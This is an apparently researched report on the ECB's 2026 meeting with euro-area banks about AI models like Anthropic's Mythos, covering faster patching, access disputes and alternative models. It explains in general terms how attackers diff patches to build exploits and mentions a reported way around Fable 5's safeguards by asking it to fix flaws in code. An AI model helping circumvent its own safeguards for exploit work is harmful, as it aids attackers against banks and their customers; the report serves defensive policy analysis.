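Elderson mentioned only supervised banks, while AFP's source described a wider group. The two descriptions could both be accurate if banks were the main audience and officials and banking associations also attended. More than 300 participants would be nearly three for every significant bank, so the total could have included all of these groups.

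It is unclear whom the banks sent. The Americans had gathered chief executives, and the trade press wrote before the ECB's meeting that the ECB had summoned "bank leaders", but neither AFP nor the ECB officials mentioned the participants' rank. Their rank matters because ECB officials argued a week later that boards had to take charge of the problem. A call with heads of security would have been useful for exchanging technical advice but would have done less to involve directors.

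The format probably also limited how frank people could be, since a bank was unlikely to describe its own unpatched systems in front of hundreds of people, many of them from competitors. The ECB could tell everyone the same thing at once and let a few speakers share their experience. But it probably learned more about each bank's readiness from the confidential questioning that began in April, which Canepa reported had been going on "for weeks".

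### Did US banks share what they had found?

At least one did share something. The only evidence is de Guindos's remark, but it is good evidence because he was a senior ECB official speaking publicly the day after the meeting.

He did not name the bank. JPMorgan Chase is an obvious candidate because it was one of Anthropic's original partners and the ECB supervises its European subsidiary. But this is only a guess, because the press had by then reported that several US banks had access.

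He also did not disclose what the bank had presented. It could have listed flaws that Mythos had found, explained how it had organised the search and the repairs, or given a general impression of the model. A list of flaws seems the least likely, because flaws in the bank's own software would have been embarrassing to reveal and of little use to others, and telling 300 people about unpatched flaws in widely used products would have been dangerous.

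General lessons could still have been valuable to European banks, such as how many findings to expect, how many of them are false alarms, and which systems to search first. Elderson had similarly said in the ECB's newsletter that the shifting priorities of banks with access to Mythos might provide useful insights. A bank can say that it has moved staff from one task to another without revealing any security flaw.

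Elderson told the Financial Times that he hoped the US banks attending would share lessons from their tests. No account mentions a second presentation. AFP's source said exchanges would continue, but no account mentions a specific arrangement for US banks to keep passing on findings. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, was no more specific on 2 June, when she said in *Interview with Les Echos* (Feuerstein and Tachdjian, 2026) that the ECB had contacted banks "to facilitate knowledge-sharing across the industry".

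### Was it an emergency meeting?

The meeting was unusual and the ECB considered the matter urgent, but "emergency" is too strong a word. No attack was under way, and the ECB is not known to have given any orders. It held the meeting seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and almost two weeks after Elderson's newsletter interview, whereas the US authorities had held theirs less than a day after the announcement.

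The main support for the word comes from the *Financial Times*, which wrote that the ECB had "summoned" banks at short notice, and from Elderson's own language, which was strong for a bank supervisor. He told the newspaper that "the clock is ticking" and that banks had to go from andante to presto, the musical terms for a walking pace and a very fast one. But by 3 June he was describing the aim as a sense of urgency, not alarm.

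The ECB seems to have relied on its normal channels for about a month and then quickly organized a large meeting, so "urgent ad hoc meeting" is an accurate description.

### What the ECB asked banks to do

None of the requests that ECB officials made in public between 13 May and 3 June was legally binding in itself. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* gave a different impression, reporting that the ECB had issued a formal statement on the Wednesday after the meeting and that banks had until the end of 2026 to show they were ready.

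This is probably wrong. De Guindos did speak that Wednesday, but Reuters reported no deadline. A week later, Elderson said the "next step" would be a letter to bank chief executives, followed by targeted work with individual banks. He mentioned neither a formal statement nor a deadline. The deadline eventually set was 31 October.

American coverage also made the ECB look somewhat more formal than it was. The summary of *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) presented the ECB as the latest supervisor to act, while US regulators had set "no formal expectations". That was a fair description of the US regulators, who had acted first but put less in writing. However, the ECB had not yet sent its letter either when the article appeared on 29 May.

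The table lists the requests and how firmly each can be tied to the meeting itself.

| Request | When officials made it | Evidence that it came up on 26 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share information and experience | 13 May, before the meeting, and 3 June | Strong: both AFP's source and de Guindos described such sharing |
| Prepare action plans | No public request before June | Moderate: AFP's source gave this as a purpose, and Elderson later mentioned "practical actions" |
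| Invest more in cybersecurity | 27 May and 3 June | Uncertain: de Guindos made the request while talking about the meeting |
| Install patches faster and treat minor flaws as urgent | 13 May, before the meeting, and (on timely patching) 3 June | Indirect: the *Financial Times* expected the ECB to press for faster work, and de Guindos and Elderson both mentioned patching afterwards, but neither said that the meeting had covered it |
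| Search for flaws with existing AI tools | 13 May, and in similar terms on 2 June | None |
| Plan for severe disruption | 13 May | None |
| Watch outside providers more closely | 3 June | None |
| Put the board in charge | 2 and 3 June | None |

The meeting probably covered the points in the last four rows, because Elderson organised it and had published this advice 13 days earlier. But the accounts of the meeting are too short to confirm this.

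Elderson said on 3 June that banks' most important task was to treat AI-driven attacks as a strategic challenge for the whole firm, with boards taking clear ownership and providing enough money and tools. Buch had said much the same the day before. DORA already required boards to approve the framework for technology risk, so the request added little to their legal duties and was more about budgets and attention. A security team can find flaws by itself, but it usually needs senior backing to take an important system offline for repairs or to get money that another department wants.

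De Guindos said "we have to invest more", and he wanted small banks to do so as well as large ones. He expected the need for extra spending to be "quite structural", meaning it would not end once banks had dealt with Mythos. Elderson said banks were currently very profitable and could afford it. Neither named an amount or a share of the budget, so it would be hard to tell whether a bank had complied.

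De Guindos also wanted to make banks more aware of the need to spend, but awareness was probably not the main problem. Elderson cited a global survey that the Institute of International Finance published in February 2026, before Mythos. In it, 86% of banks' chief risk officers named cybersecurity and technology risk as a top priority for the year ahead, compared with 62% who named credit risk.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Elderson said that resilience takes years of investment in people, systems and governance and is "not a quick fix", but he also thought that attackers might have tools like Mythos very soon. Money that a bank committed in June 2026 would mostly help it against later models, so for the coming months it had to rely on the staff and systems it already had.

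Elderson acknowledged that small banks would find it harder to pay for these measures. The ECB was then easing its supervision of small, simple banks to make it more proportionate to their risks, but he insisted that this must not weaken their risk management. He offered to help them by sharing good practices collected from across the banking system.

**Severe disruption.** In the newsletter interview, Elderson asked banks to update their resilience plans because severe disruptions had become more likely. He said attackers might also hit infrastructure that banks depend on, and in Zurich he listed cloud providers, telecommunications, payment systems, electricity and water. He also recalled the CrowdStrike incident of 2024, in which computers crashed at companies in many industries at once. Banks cannot repair such systems themselves, so they can only monitor their providers, as Elderson also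 asked, and prepare to work without their services for a while.

Buch told Feuerstein and Tachdjian that an attack on a provider used by several banks could endanger the whole financial system. The ECB asked banks to prepare for worse scenarios, but Buch had no plans for a new system-wide cyber stress test to check whether they had. That decision is defensible, since a stress test would have occupied many of the specialists who were supposed to be finding and fixing flaws.

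Elderson asked banks that were waiting for Mythos to search for flaws with existing AI tools. He repeatedly said that lack of access was no excuse for inaction, and Buch also told banks to use existing technology. The evidence on cheaper models supports this advice, but those models raise more false alarms, so a bank that followed the advice would need more people to check the results.

Elderson said that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision already used AI. That figure covers any use of AI, including customer-service chatbots, so it does not show how many banks could use AI to search their own code for vulnerabilities.

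Elderson was most specific about patches. He told the Financial Times that when a large software company released one, an attacker could "maybe" work out the underlying flaw "in 30 minutes" instead of weeks. Working out a flaw is only part of building an exploit. Anthropic's June tests of Mythos on new Windows flaws were in line with this.

Elderson concluded that banks needed procedures for applying patches "much faster than what is now seen as market practice". In the newsletter he had gone further and asked banks to fix even minor vulnerabilities right away, because Mythos could combine several of them into a serious attack. But he had also said that each bank should base its response on its own risks. The two pieces of advice are hard to follow together, because a bank that treats every flaw as urgent has no way to decide which to fix first. He did not say how many hours or days a bank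 should take.

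## Why is it hard for a bank to patch faster?

Installing a patch takes a few minutes on a phone, but a large bank has thousands of connected systems, some of which process payments day and night. Installation is often the shortest step in patching them.

### From discovery to installation

In an invented example, a researcher finds a flaw in a file-transfer program that a bank runs on 300 servers. The bank did not write the program and usually cannot fix it itself, so it first depends on the maker for a fix.

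The researcher normally tells the maker privately and waits before publishing anything. This is a convention, not a legal duty, and for severe flaws the wait is often as long as 90 days, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. During the wait, the maker reproduces the flaw, then writes and tests a fix. It then releases the patch to all its customers, usually with a notice that rates how serious the flaw is.

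Now the bank's own work starts:

1. It finds out which of its systems contain the program, including copies inside products from other suppliers.
2. It decides how urgent the patch is. This depends on how severe the flaw is, how likely someone is to exploit it, and what an attacker could do on those particular systems.
3. It installs the patch on test systems and checks that everything connected to the program still works, such as a nightly exchange of payment files.
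4. The managers responsible for the affected services approve the change, along with a plan for undoing it.
5. Staff install the patch, often at night or on a weekend, when an interruption would bother fewer customers. They start with a few servers and continue if nothing breaks.
6. They scan all 300 servers to confirm that the patch is there, because some installations fail without an error message and some machines may have been off.

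Banks can rush a patch through these steps in an emergency, but this works best when emergencies are rare. Some of the steps are also compulsory. The ESRB noted that financial regulation requires structured processes for changes, testing and risk assessment, which keep systems stable but can slow down defensive measures.

Slow patching had already hurt a very large bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. In 2023, hackers hit it with ransomware through a known flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to company networks. Risk.net's *Beating the drum on cyber risk* reports that Citrix had flagged the flaw four weeks earlier and already proposed a patch. The asset manager TCW discovered an attack through the same flaw on the same day. Any bank that patched once a month could have been just as late.

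### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch usually changes a program's code at or near the flaw. An attacker who has the program from before and after the update can compare the two and see what the maker changed.

For example, a program might reserve space for 100 characters of input but never check whether the input is longer. The patch adds the missing check. Anyone who sees the new check can guess that overlong input causes trouble on every computer still running the old version. An attacker then has to search only the few places that changed instead of the whole program.

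Using a patch to build an exploit used to take skill and patience. An update may contain hundreds of changes unrelated to security, and for commercial software the attacker often has only the finished program, which is much harder to read than source code. The attacker had to work out which change fixed the flaw, find a way to trigger the flaw, and turn it into a reliable exploit. An AI model can read all the changes, guess which one fixes a flaw, test the guess on an unpatched copy, and revise it if it fails. An attacker can also run many copies of the model at once.

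Software makers cannot easily avoid this, because they have to give customers the new code to protect them, and attackers can be customers too. In open-source projects, the fix may be public before the update is ready, as happened with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into exploits.

### Minutes or hours?

Press reports about the May meeting made attackers sound even faster than Elderson had. The Next Web wrote that AI could exploit flaws "within minutes of a fix's release", and FStech also described attackers identifying and exploiting flaws within minutes. Elderson's phrase in the ECB newsletter was "a matter of hours, or even faster".

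The difference comes from confusing finding a flaw with carrying out a whole attack. Both articles drew on Elderson's remark to the Financial Times about 30 minutes, which was only about identifying the flaw behind a patch. The Star stayed closer to his words when it reported that AI could "uncover" vulnerabilities within minutes. In the newsletter, he was describing whole attacks, which also require an exploit.

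Anthropic's June tests on Windows support this reading. A capable model may need minutes to find the flaw behind a patch and hours to exploit it.

Later publications also gave inconsistent figures. The ESRB wrote in July that the time available for patching had shrunk "from weeks to hours", whereas Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* summarised the ESRB's separate warning as a fall "from days to minutes". *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), put the change at "weeks to minutes". Hours is the better-supported figure for a complete exploit.

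The attacker still has to pick a target, reach the vulnerable system and avoid detection. After breaking in, though, an attacker can move quickly. Crisanto and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that criminals in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to others on the same network.

Whether an exploit takes 30 minutes or six hours makes little practical difference to most banks, because they could rarely get a patch for an important system through all six steps even in six hours. The change from weeks to hours matters much more.

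### An illustration with numbers

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a bank installs patches once a month, and a software maker releases a patch just after the bank's latest round. The bank installs that patch 30 days later. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, they can use it against the bank for 30 − 21 = 9 days. If they need six hours, they can use it for 29.75 days.

| Time from release to installation | Exposure if an exploit takes three weeks | Exposure if an exploit takes six hours |
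| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 9 days | 29.75 days |
| 14 days | none | 13.75 days |
| 3 days | none | 2.75 days |

A bank that installed every patch within two weeks used to finish before attackers had built a working exploit. When an exploit takes six hours to build, the bank is exposed for nearly the whole two weeks.

The 30-day row describes the patch that waits longest to be installed. If patches come out evenly over the month, cutting the time to an exploit from three weeks to six hours raises the bank's average exposure per patch roughly elevenfold, from 1.35 days to about 14.75 days. The share of patches the bank installs before an exploit exists falls from 70% to less than 1%.

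Exposure here means only that somebody could have a working exploit. It does not mean that anyone uses it against this bank.

A bank that patches more often can still fall behind, because the number of patches is growing too. Suppose the bank receives 100 patches a month and can test 120, so it keeps up. If the number of patches doubles to 200 and testing capacity stays the same, the bank falls behind by 80 patches every month. After six months it has a backlog of 480, which would take four months to test. If the bank tests patches in order of arrival, a new one now waits four months.

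Raising capacity to 200 a month would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear it in another six months, the bank would have to test 280 patches a month, more than twice what it could do at the start.

Real patches are less uniform than this. Makers often bundle many fixes into one update, which saves testing. But a bigger update changes more code, so it is harder to find the cause when something breaks. Doubling may also be too low an assumption. Deloitte wrote that organisations were going from tens of required patches to thousands, and that the usual testing cycles and staged releases would break down. Deloitte sells advice on this problem, so its forecast deserves some scepticism.

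### Staff, inventories and old systems

Patching faster can be expensive. Bank of America, one of the world's largest banks, hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found and spent more than $100 million, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*. Smaller banks may not be able to afford that.

A bank just above the ECB's threshold of €30 billion in assets has a far smaller budget than the largest banks, but it may use many of the same products and receive many of the same patches. The ESRB expected weaker institutions to carry a disproportionate burden because some costs, such as licences for security tools, do not shrink with the size of the bank. Even a bank with enough money can't quickly hire people who understand its systems.

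A bank cannot patch a program it does not know it has, so an incomplete inventory hinders patching from the start. Lists of servers and purchased products are hard to keep up to date after decades of mergers and departmental projects. Open-source components are even harder to track, because a supplier may have built one into a product without the bank choosing it. DORA's register of technology providers helps, but the ESRB warned that it might miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components.

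In the example above, a bank that knows about only 285 of its 300 servers could patch all 285 within a day and still leave 15 servers open to attack, even though its records would show the job as complete.

Old systems may no longer get patches because their makers have stopped releasing them or gone out of business, and the designers often did not have today's attackers in mind. When a patch exists, it can be hard to test because other systems rely on the old one in ways nobody wrote down. Replacing a core banking system takes years. In the meantime, a bank can isolate the system, limit who can reach it and watch it closely, which reduces the danger but doesn't fix the flaw.

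### Waiting for someone else's patch

Banks buy much of their software and rent much of their computing power. They have to wait for suppliers to release patches for the software they buy. Cloud providers often install patches themselves, and the bank can only ask when they will do it.

*FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026) reported that FIS, a US company that supplies software to banks around the world, was rolling out monthly security patches in November 2026 and more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity. The rollout came seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and a monthly schedule is still slow compared with an exploit that takes six hours.

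Delays at suppliers and banks can also add up. Suppose a supplier's product contains an open-source component with a flaw. Once the component's developers publish a fix, attackers can study it. If the supplier has just released its monthly update, the fix has to wait for the next one, 30 days later. If the bank has then just finished its own monthly round of patching, it installs the update after another 30 days. The bank has been exposed for almost 60 days, even though both companies kept to their schedules.

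A bank can put patch deadlines into its contracts, but a single customer has little bargaining power over a dominant provider. Open-source developers may have no contract with anyone, and some are volunteers. The ESRB concluded that banks could not solve this individually and that software makers, open-source developers, AI companies and authorities would have to work together.

### When the update is the problem

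Banks test patches because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organisations. The ESRB called it the largest operational incident in history and cited estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies by revenue more than $5 billion.

The CrowdStrike incident shows what can happen when a faulty update goes to a very large number of machines at once. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small group first, it would probably have noticed the crashes and stopped the rollout. The comparison with patching is imperfect, because the update changed how the software detected threats rather than fixing a vulnerability, and because it reached customers automatically, so most banks had no chance to test it first.

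If a bank installs a patch in stages, starting with 5% of its servers and waiting two days for problems to appear, the other 95% remain open to attack in the meantime. This delay added no risk when exploits took three weeks to develop, but when they take six hours, the bank has to choose between the risk of an outage and the risk of a break-in.

The ESRB used the term "unpatchable time windows" for cases in which nobody could develop, test and install a patch before attackers had an exploit. It also expected more accidental outages as banks patched critical systems more often. Banks had already raised the matter with the ECB in May, when *Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by the lobby group AFME, asked supervisors to tolerate more downtime for patching.

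### Should a bank patch everything at once?

In May, Elderson asked banks to treat even minor flaws as urgent and fix them right away. A bank could hardly do this. Rushing most of the fixes would also be wasted effort, because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws.

If attackers used 2% of flaws, for example, a bank that patched everything would install about 50 patches for every one that closed a flaw attackers used.

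The low share of flaws that attackers exploit offers limited reassurance. If the number of flaws doubled and the share stayed the same, the number exploited would double too. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. The share may also be low partly because exploits used to take a lot of work to develop, and AI is reducing that work.

Even when an exploit is easy to build, an attacker needs a worthwhile target and a way to reach the vulnerable system. With many flaws, the attacker has neither, which is a reason for banks to rank flaws by risk and patch the riskiest first.

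For some products, ranking fixes saves little work. Microsoft combines Windows fixes into cumulative updates, so a bank does not install each one separately, and patching everything can be easier than picking out individual fixes. But attackers can also get hints about many flaws at once from each update.

Many other flaws have no patch at all. Crisanto and colleagues note Anthropic's report that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. A bank cannot install a patch until the software's maker has written it, which takes time. As makers catch up, the unpatched share should fall, and banks should expect many new patches.

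Even before Mythos, organisations were also struggling to fix the most important flaws. Crisanto and colleagues cite a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability and 13% by using stolen login details. These figures cover organisations of all kinds, and banks may do better. But if a bank hasn't fixed its critical flaws, adding thousands of minor ones to the same queue will probably make it less safe.

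Rushing patches also causes outages. Suppose that one in 500 untested patches brings down an important service (again, a made-up figure). A bank that rushed through 200 patches a month would have almost five serious outages a year. If it rushed only the 20 most urgent each month and tested the rest properly, the rushed patches would cause about one outage every two years.

Elderson nevertheless had a point about minor flaws, because banks usually rate each flaw by itself, and Mythos could combine several low-rated flaws into a serious attack. A bank with 50 unpatched minor flaws has 1,225 possible pairs. The vast majority would be useless to an attacker, but nobody can check them all by hand. A bank that always patches minor flaws last will also accumulate more of them.

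Ranking vulnerabilities by urgency also takes work. The ESRB pointed out that current methods require a separate risk assessment for each one, which can create a bottleneck when many critical flaws appear at once. For an ordinary office laptop, installing an update automatically often takes less work than deciding whether it is urgent.

A combined attack works only if every part of it works, so a bank can often stop it by fixing the flaw that lets the attacker in, even if the others remain. The attacker may find another flaw to use, but that is harder if the bank has patched its internet-facing systems and divided its network into compartments. This is a reason to rank flaws by where they are as well as by how severe they look. A bank may need to patch a minor flaw in a public login page the same day, while a serious one on an isolated machine can wait for proper testing.

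Elderson's advice was therefore too sweeping if taken literally, though it was a useful warning against leaving minor flaws unpatched for months. The ECB later came closer to advising banks to rank their patches. In her July letter to bank chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told banks to prepare for more frequent patching in larger volumes, but also to put the most exposed systems first and keep operations stable.

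When even the fastest safe patch would come too late, a bank has to rely on other defences. It can switch off the vulnerable function, block the traffic that would trigger the flaw, or watch the affected systems more closely until the patch is ready. Crisanto and colleagues describe a case from Mexico in which one attacker, working mainly with two commercial AI products, broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords, dividing up networks and monitoring individual computers could have dealt with many of the weaknesses the attacker used.

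## Could euro-area banks use Mythos themselves?

Euro-area banks could not use Mythos in May 2026, according to Elderson. No euro-area bank is publicly known to have obtained the model by early December, although by then banks' security teams could apply for newer versions. Spain's BBVA did have access to a rival model from OpenAI two weeks before the ECB's meeting.

### Who was in Project Glasswing?

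Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April, it named eleven outside partners. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. Most of the others were large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

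Press reports around the time of the ECB's meeting put Project Glasswing's membership at 40 to 50, which is about right but slightly low. Eleven partners and more than 40 others make at least 52, and Anthropic gave the total as "approximately 50" on 22 May. The figure of 40 probably comes from counting only the unnamed organisations. A week after the meeting, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, for a total of around 200 once the new ones had met its security requirements.

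Members could use Mythos to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine programs without the source code, and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic's usage credits covered much of the early cost. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, which a large bank could easily afford.

Getting in was harder, because Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June entrants could affect more than 100 million people. A bank's own code matters mainly to that bank and its customers, so most banks were not obvious candidates. But this does not explain why several US banks got in and no euro-area bank did. A source told Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain of Reuters that Bank of America had been a member from the start, and other US banks said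 later in April that they had access too.

Until mid-May, members also had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said members had wanted this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Anthropic then changed the rules under pressure from US lawmakers and others. Quartz (2026) reported on 19 May that members could now disclose their membership and share findings, tools, advice and code with regulators, industry groups and the public, as long as they gave software makers time to fix the flaws.

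Under the old rules, the US bank that presented at the ECB's meeting on 26 May might have had to leave out what it had learned from Mythos. The new rules allowed members to share what they learned but did not require it, so European banks still depended on the goodwill of competitors.

### US banks with European subsidiaries

The statement that no European bank had Mythos refers to banking groups based in Europe. It is not publicly known whether staff at J.P. Morgan SE and the other US-owned subsidiaries under ECB supervision could use the model.

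Britain's experience suggests that some could. Harriet Rees, a banker who advises the British government on AI, said in July that very few banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK operations of US lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

Even without direct access, a subsidiary would probably benefit, because banking groups tend to share computer systems. If the parent finds and fixes a flaw in a shared payment program, the subsidiary gets the fix too. The ECB was therefore applying the same rules to banks whose parents had searched their systems with Mythos and to banks without access to it. It could question J.P. Morgan SE about the subsidiary's own systems, but it does not supervise JPMorgan Chase in New York and had no obvious way to make the parent share its findings with European competitors.

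### The dispute over access

European officials objected early to the limits on access. Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, said on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. He also wanted to prevent misuse. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access too, according to The Next Web.

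Anthropic argued that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It therefore wanted to give defenders a head start, beginning with those whose fixes would protect the most people.

Deutsche Bank's Christian Sewing said that everyone was trying to gain access to Mythos, but that it was right to limit access for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

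Anthropic's reasoning is convincing as a case against releasing Mythos to the public, but weaker as a reason to exclude the roughly 110 banks the ECB supervises directly. These banks are easy to identify and have little reason to misuse the model. Each new member adds staff who could leak access and accounts that hackers could steal, so careful checks would have been reasonable, but Anthropic evidently thought some US banks could pass them.

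Elderson called the lack of access unfortunate and did not defend the restriction. He argued that attackers would not wait for the dispute to end. In the ECB's newsletter, he said that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more important for banks to act. The advice is sound because a bank can patch faster, divide up its network and rehearse its recovery without Mythos.

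ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) was more critical, arguing that the ECB was pressing banks to use a tool it could not provide. ActuIA was right that DORA requires banks to manage technology risk without giving them a right to any particular AI model. But Elderson had asked banks to use the AI tools they already had, which they could do without Mythos.

### What came of the EU's talks with Anthropic?

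One source told Reuters in April that European banks might get Mythos within days, and another said it could take days or weeks, according to *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). The sources did not publicly say which banks would be included, and no such rollout is known to have followed.

On 4 May, European Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed that the EU was in talks with Anthropic. The idea he described was to test companies' and banks' systems for the kinds of flaws that Mythos finds, which is narrower than giving banks the model itself.

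A week later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage" as those with OpenAI, which had already offered access, according to Quartz (2026). By mid-month, Spanish officials were calling the negotiations deadlocked.

Neither side has explained publicly what held them up. ActuIA blamed a commercial decision by Anthropic, but that explanation is incomplete, since Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before expanding Glasswing in June. Being outside the United States did not always prevent access. Startmag's *Why BNP Paribas relies on the French company Mistral* noted that Japan had gained access while Europe remained excluded.

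The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic mentioned power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the sectors it had added, but not banking. It declined to name the new members (Quartz, 2026), so they could have included a euro-area bank.

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received a newer model, Mythos 5, and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after selected partners got Mythos 5. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models.

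ENISA's tests could help the EU judge the danger and could find flaws in common software. But ENISA does not run or supervise banks, and its tests are no substitute for a bank searching its own code.

### The US order of 12 June

Two and a half weeks after the ECB's meeting, the US government issued an order that showed how easily it could cut off access to American models. The order concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked or limited risky tasks, including many in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the restricted successor to Mythos Preview.

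A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

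Mythos Preview, the model behind the ECB's meeting, was not on the list. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that all its other models would stay available, which implies that Glasswing members could keep using Mythos Preview. Headlines that used only the name "Mythos" made the shutdown sound broader than it was.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. If that is accurate, the government was worried about much the same task that the ECB wanted banks to perform with AI. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account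 shows that such models are hard to regulate because a bank and an attacker can make the same request.

By 27 June, the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026), and the suspension ended on 1 July. Organisations elsewhere waited longer. In mid-July, Anthropic told Seers that it had begun to provide the model outside the United States and was coordinating further expansion with the government. Large British banks still had no date for access.

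The shutdown probably did little immediate harm to euro-area banks. None is known to have had access to Mythos 5, and those that used Fable 5 lost it for less than three weeks. The bigger problem was for their planning, because a bank that relies on an American model to find its security flaws could lose it overnight because of a foreign government's decision. DORA requires banks to prepare for the failure of important technology providers.

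### What could banks use instead?

OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic in Europe. On 7 May it began a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted security teams (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber*, 2026). On 12 May it said it was giving BBVA, Deutsche Telekom and dozens of other European companies access to its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber (Sandle, *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*, 2026).

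FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* (2026) reports that Santander, another Spanish bank, had access by early June. The article is about banks in Britain, so it may refer only to Santander's British subsidiary.

Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos depends on the task. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue* quoted the UK's AISI as saying that GPT-5.5 "may be the strongest model we have tested", and suggested that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could with Mythos. This was too optimistic, because Epoch AI found that Mythos led on the harder tests, but its lead was mainly in building exploits. Banks mostly need to find and fix flaws, though a working exploit helps them prove that a flaw is serious.

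The French company Mistral was developing a cybersecurity model as a European alternative. Several banks were helping, including BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, presented the project as a matter of technological sovereignty, and a European supplier would have reduced the risk of another shutdown from Washington. But in May the model was still in development and had no release date, so it could not help with the urgent work the ECB wanted.

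On the day of the ECB's meeting, BNP Paribas renewed its partnership with Mistral for three years and extended it to joint research (BNP Paribas, 2026). The two companies announced nothing concrete about cybersecurity. BNP's chief information officer, Marc Camus, played down the dispute over Mythos by saying that "there are other models from other firms", according to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. Camus had a partnership to promote, but he was right that banks had other options.

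Banks gained another option in August with the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight Chinese model that came close to Mythos at building exploits. A bank could run it on its own computers without asking anyone for access, although some banks might hesitate to use a Chinese model for security work.

In October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Glasswing members moved to one of these levels. By late November vetted organisations could get Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also ran Claude Security, its code-scanning product, on the new model, so a bank might have been able to benefit from Mythos without working with it directly.

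| Model | Known access in the euro area | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | No bank publicly known | – |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | BBVA and other vetted companies | 12 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloads it | August 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA, but no bank publicly known | Confirmed 10 September 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Security teams can apply; no bank publicly known | 6 October 2026 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Security teams can apply; no bank publicly known | By late November 2026 |

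Some banks may have had access without saying so, since they have good reason not to tell attackers which tools they use. When S&P Global asked major European banks about Mythos, Deutsche Bank would not discuss "individual suppliers or specific AI models", and UBS declined to comment.

### How much did access matter?

The best evidence comes from US banks, but little of it is public. According to Quartz, US banks with access to Mythos were dealing with many flaws by mid-May and passed findings on to smaller banks without access. Reuters reported that their urgent repairs could interrupt customer services, according to ActuIA. Reuters wrote of "scores" of weaknesses at large US banks, while Startmag wrote of thousands. They may have counted different things, for example only urgent problems or everything the model reported, but no bank has published a breakdown.

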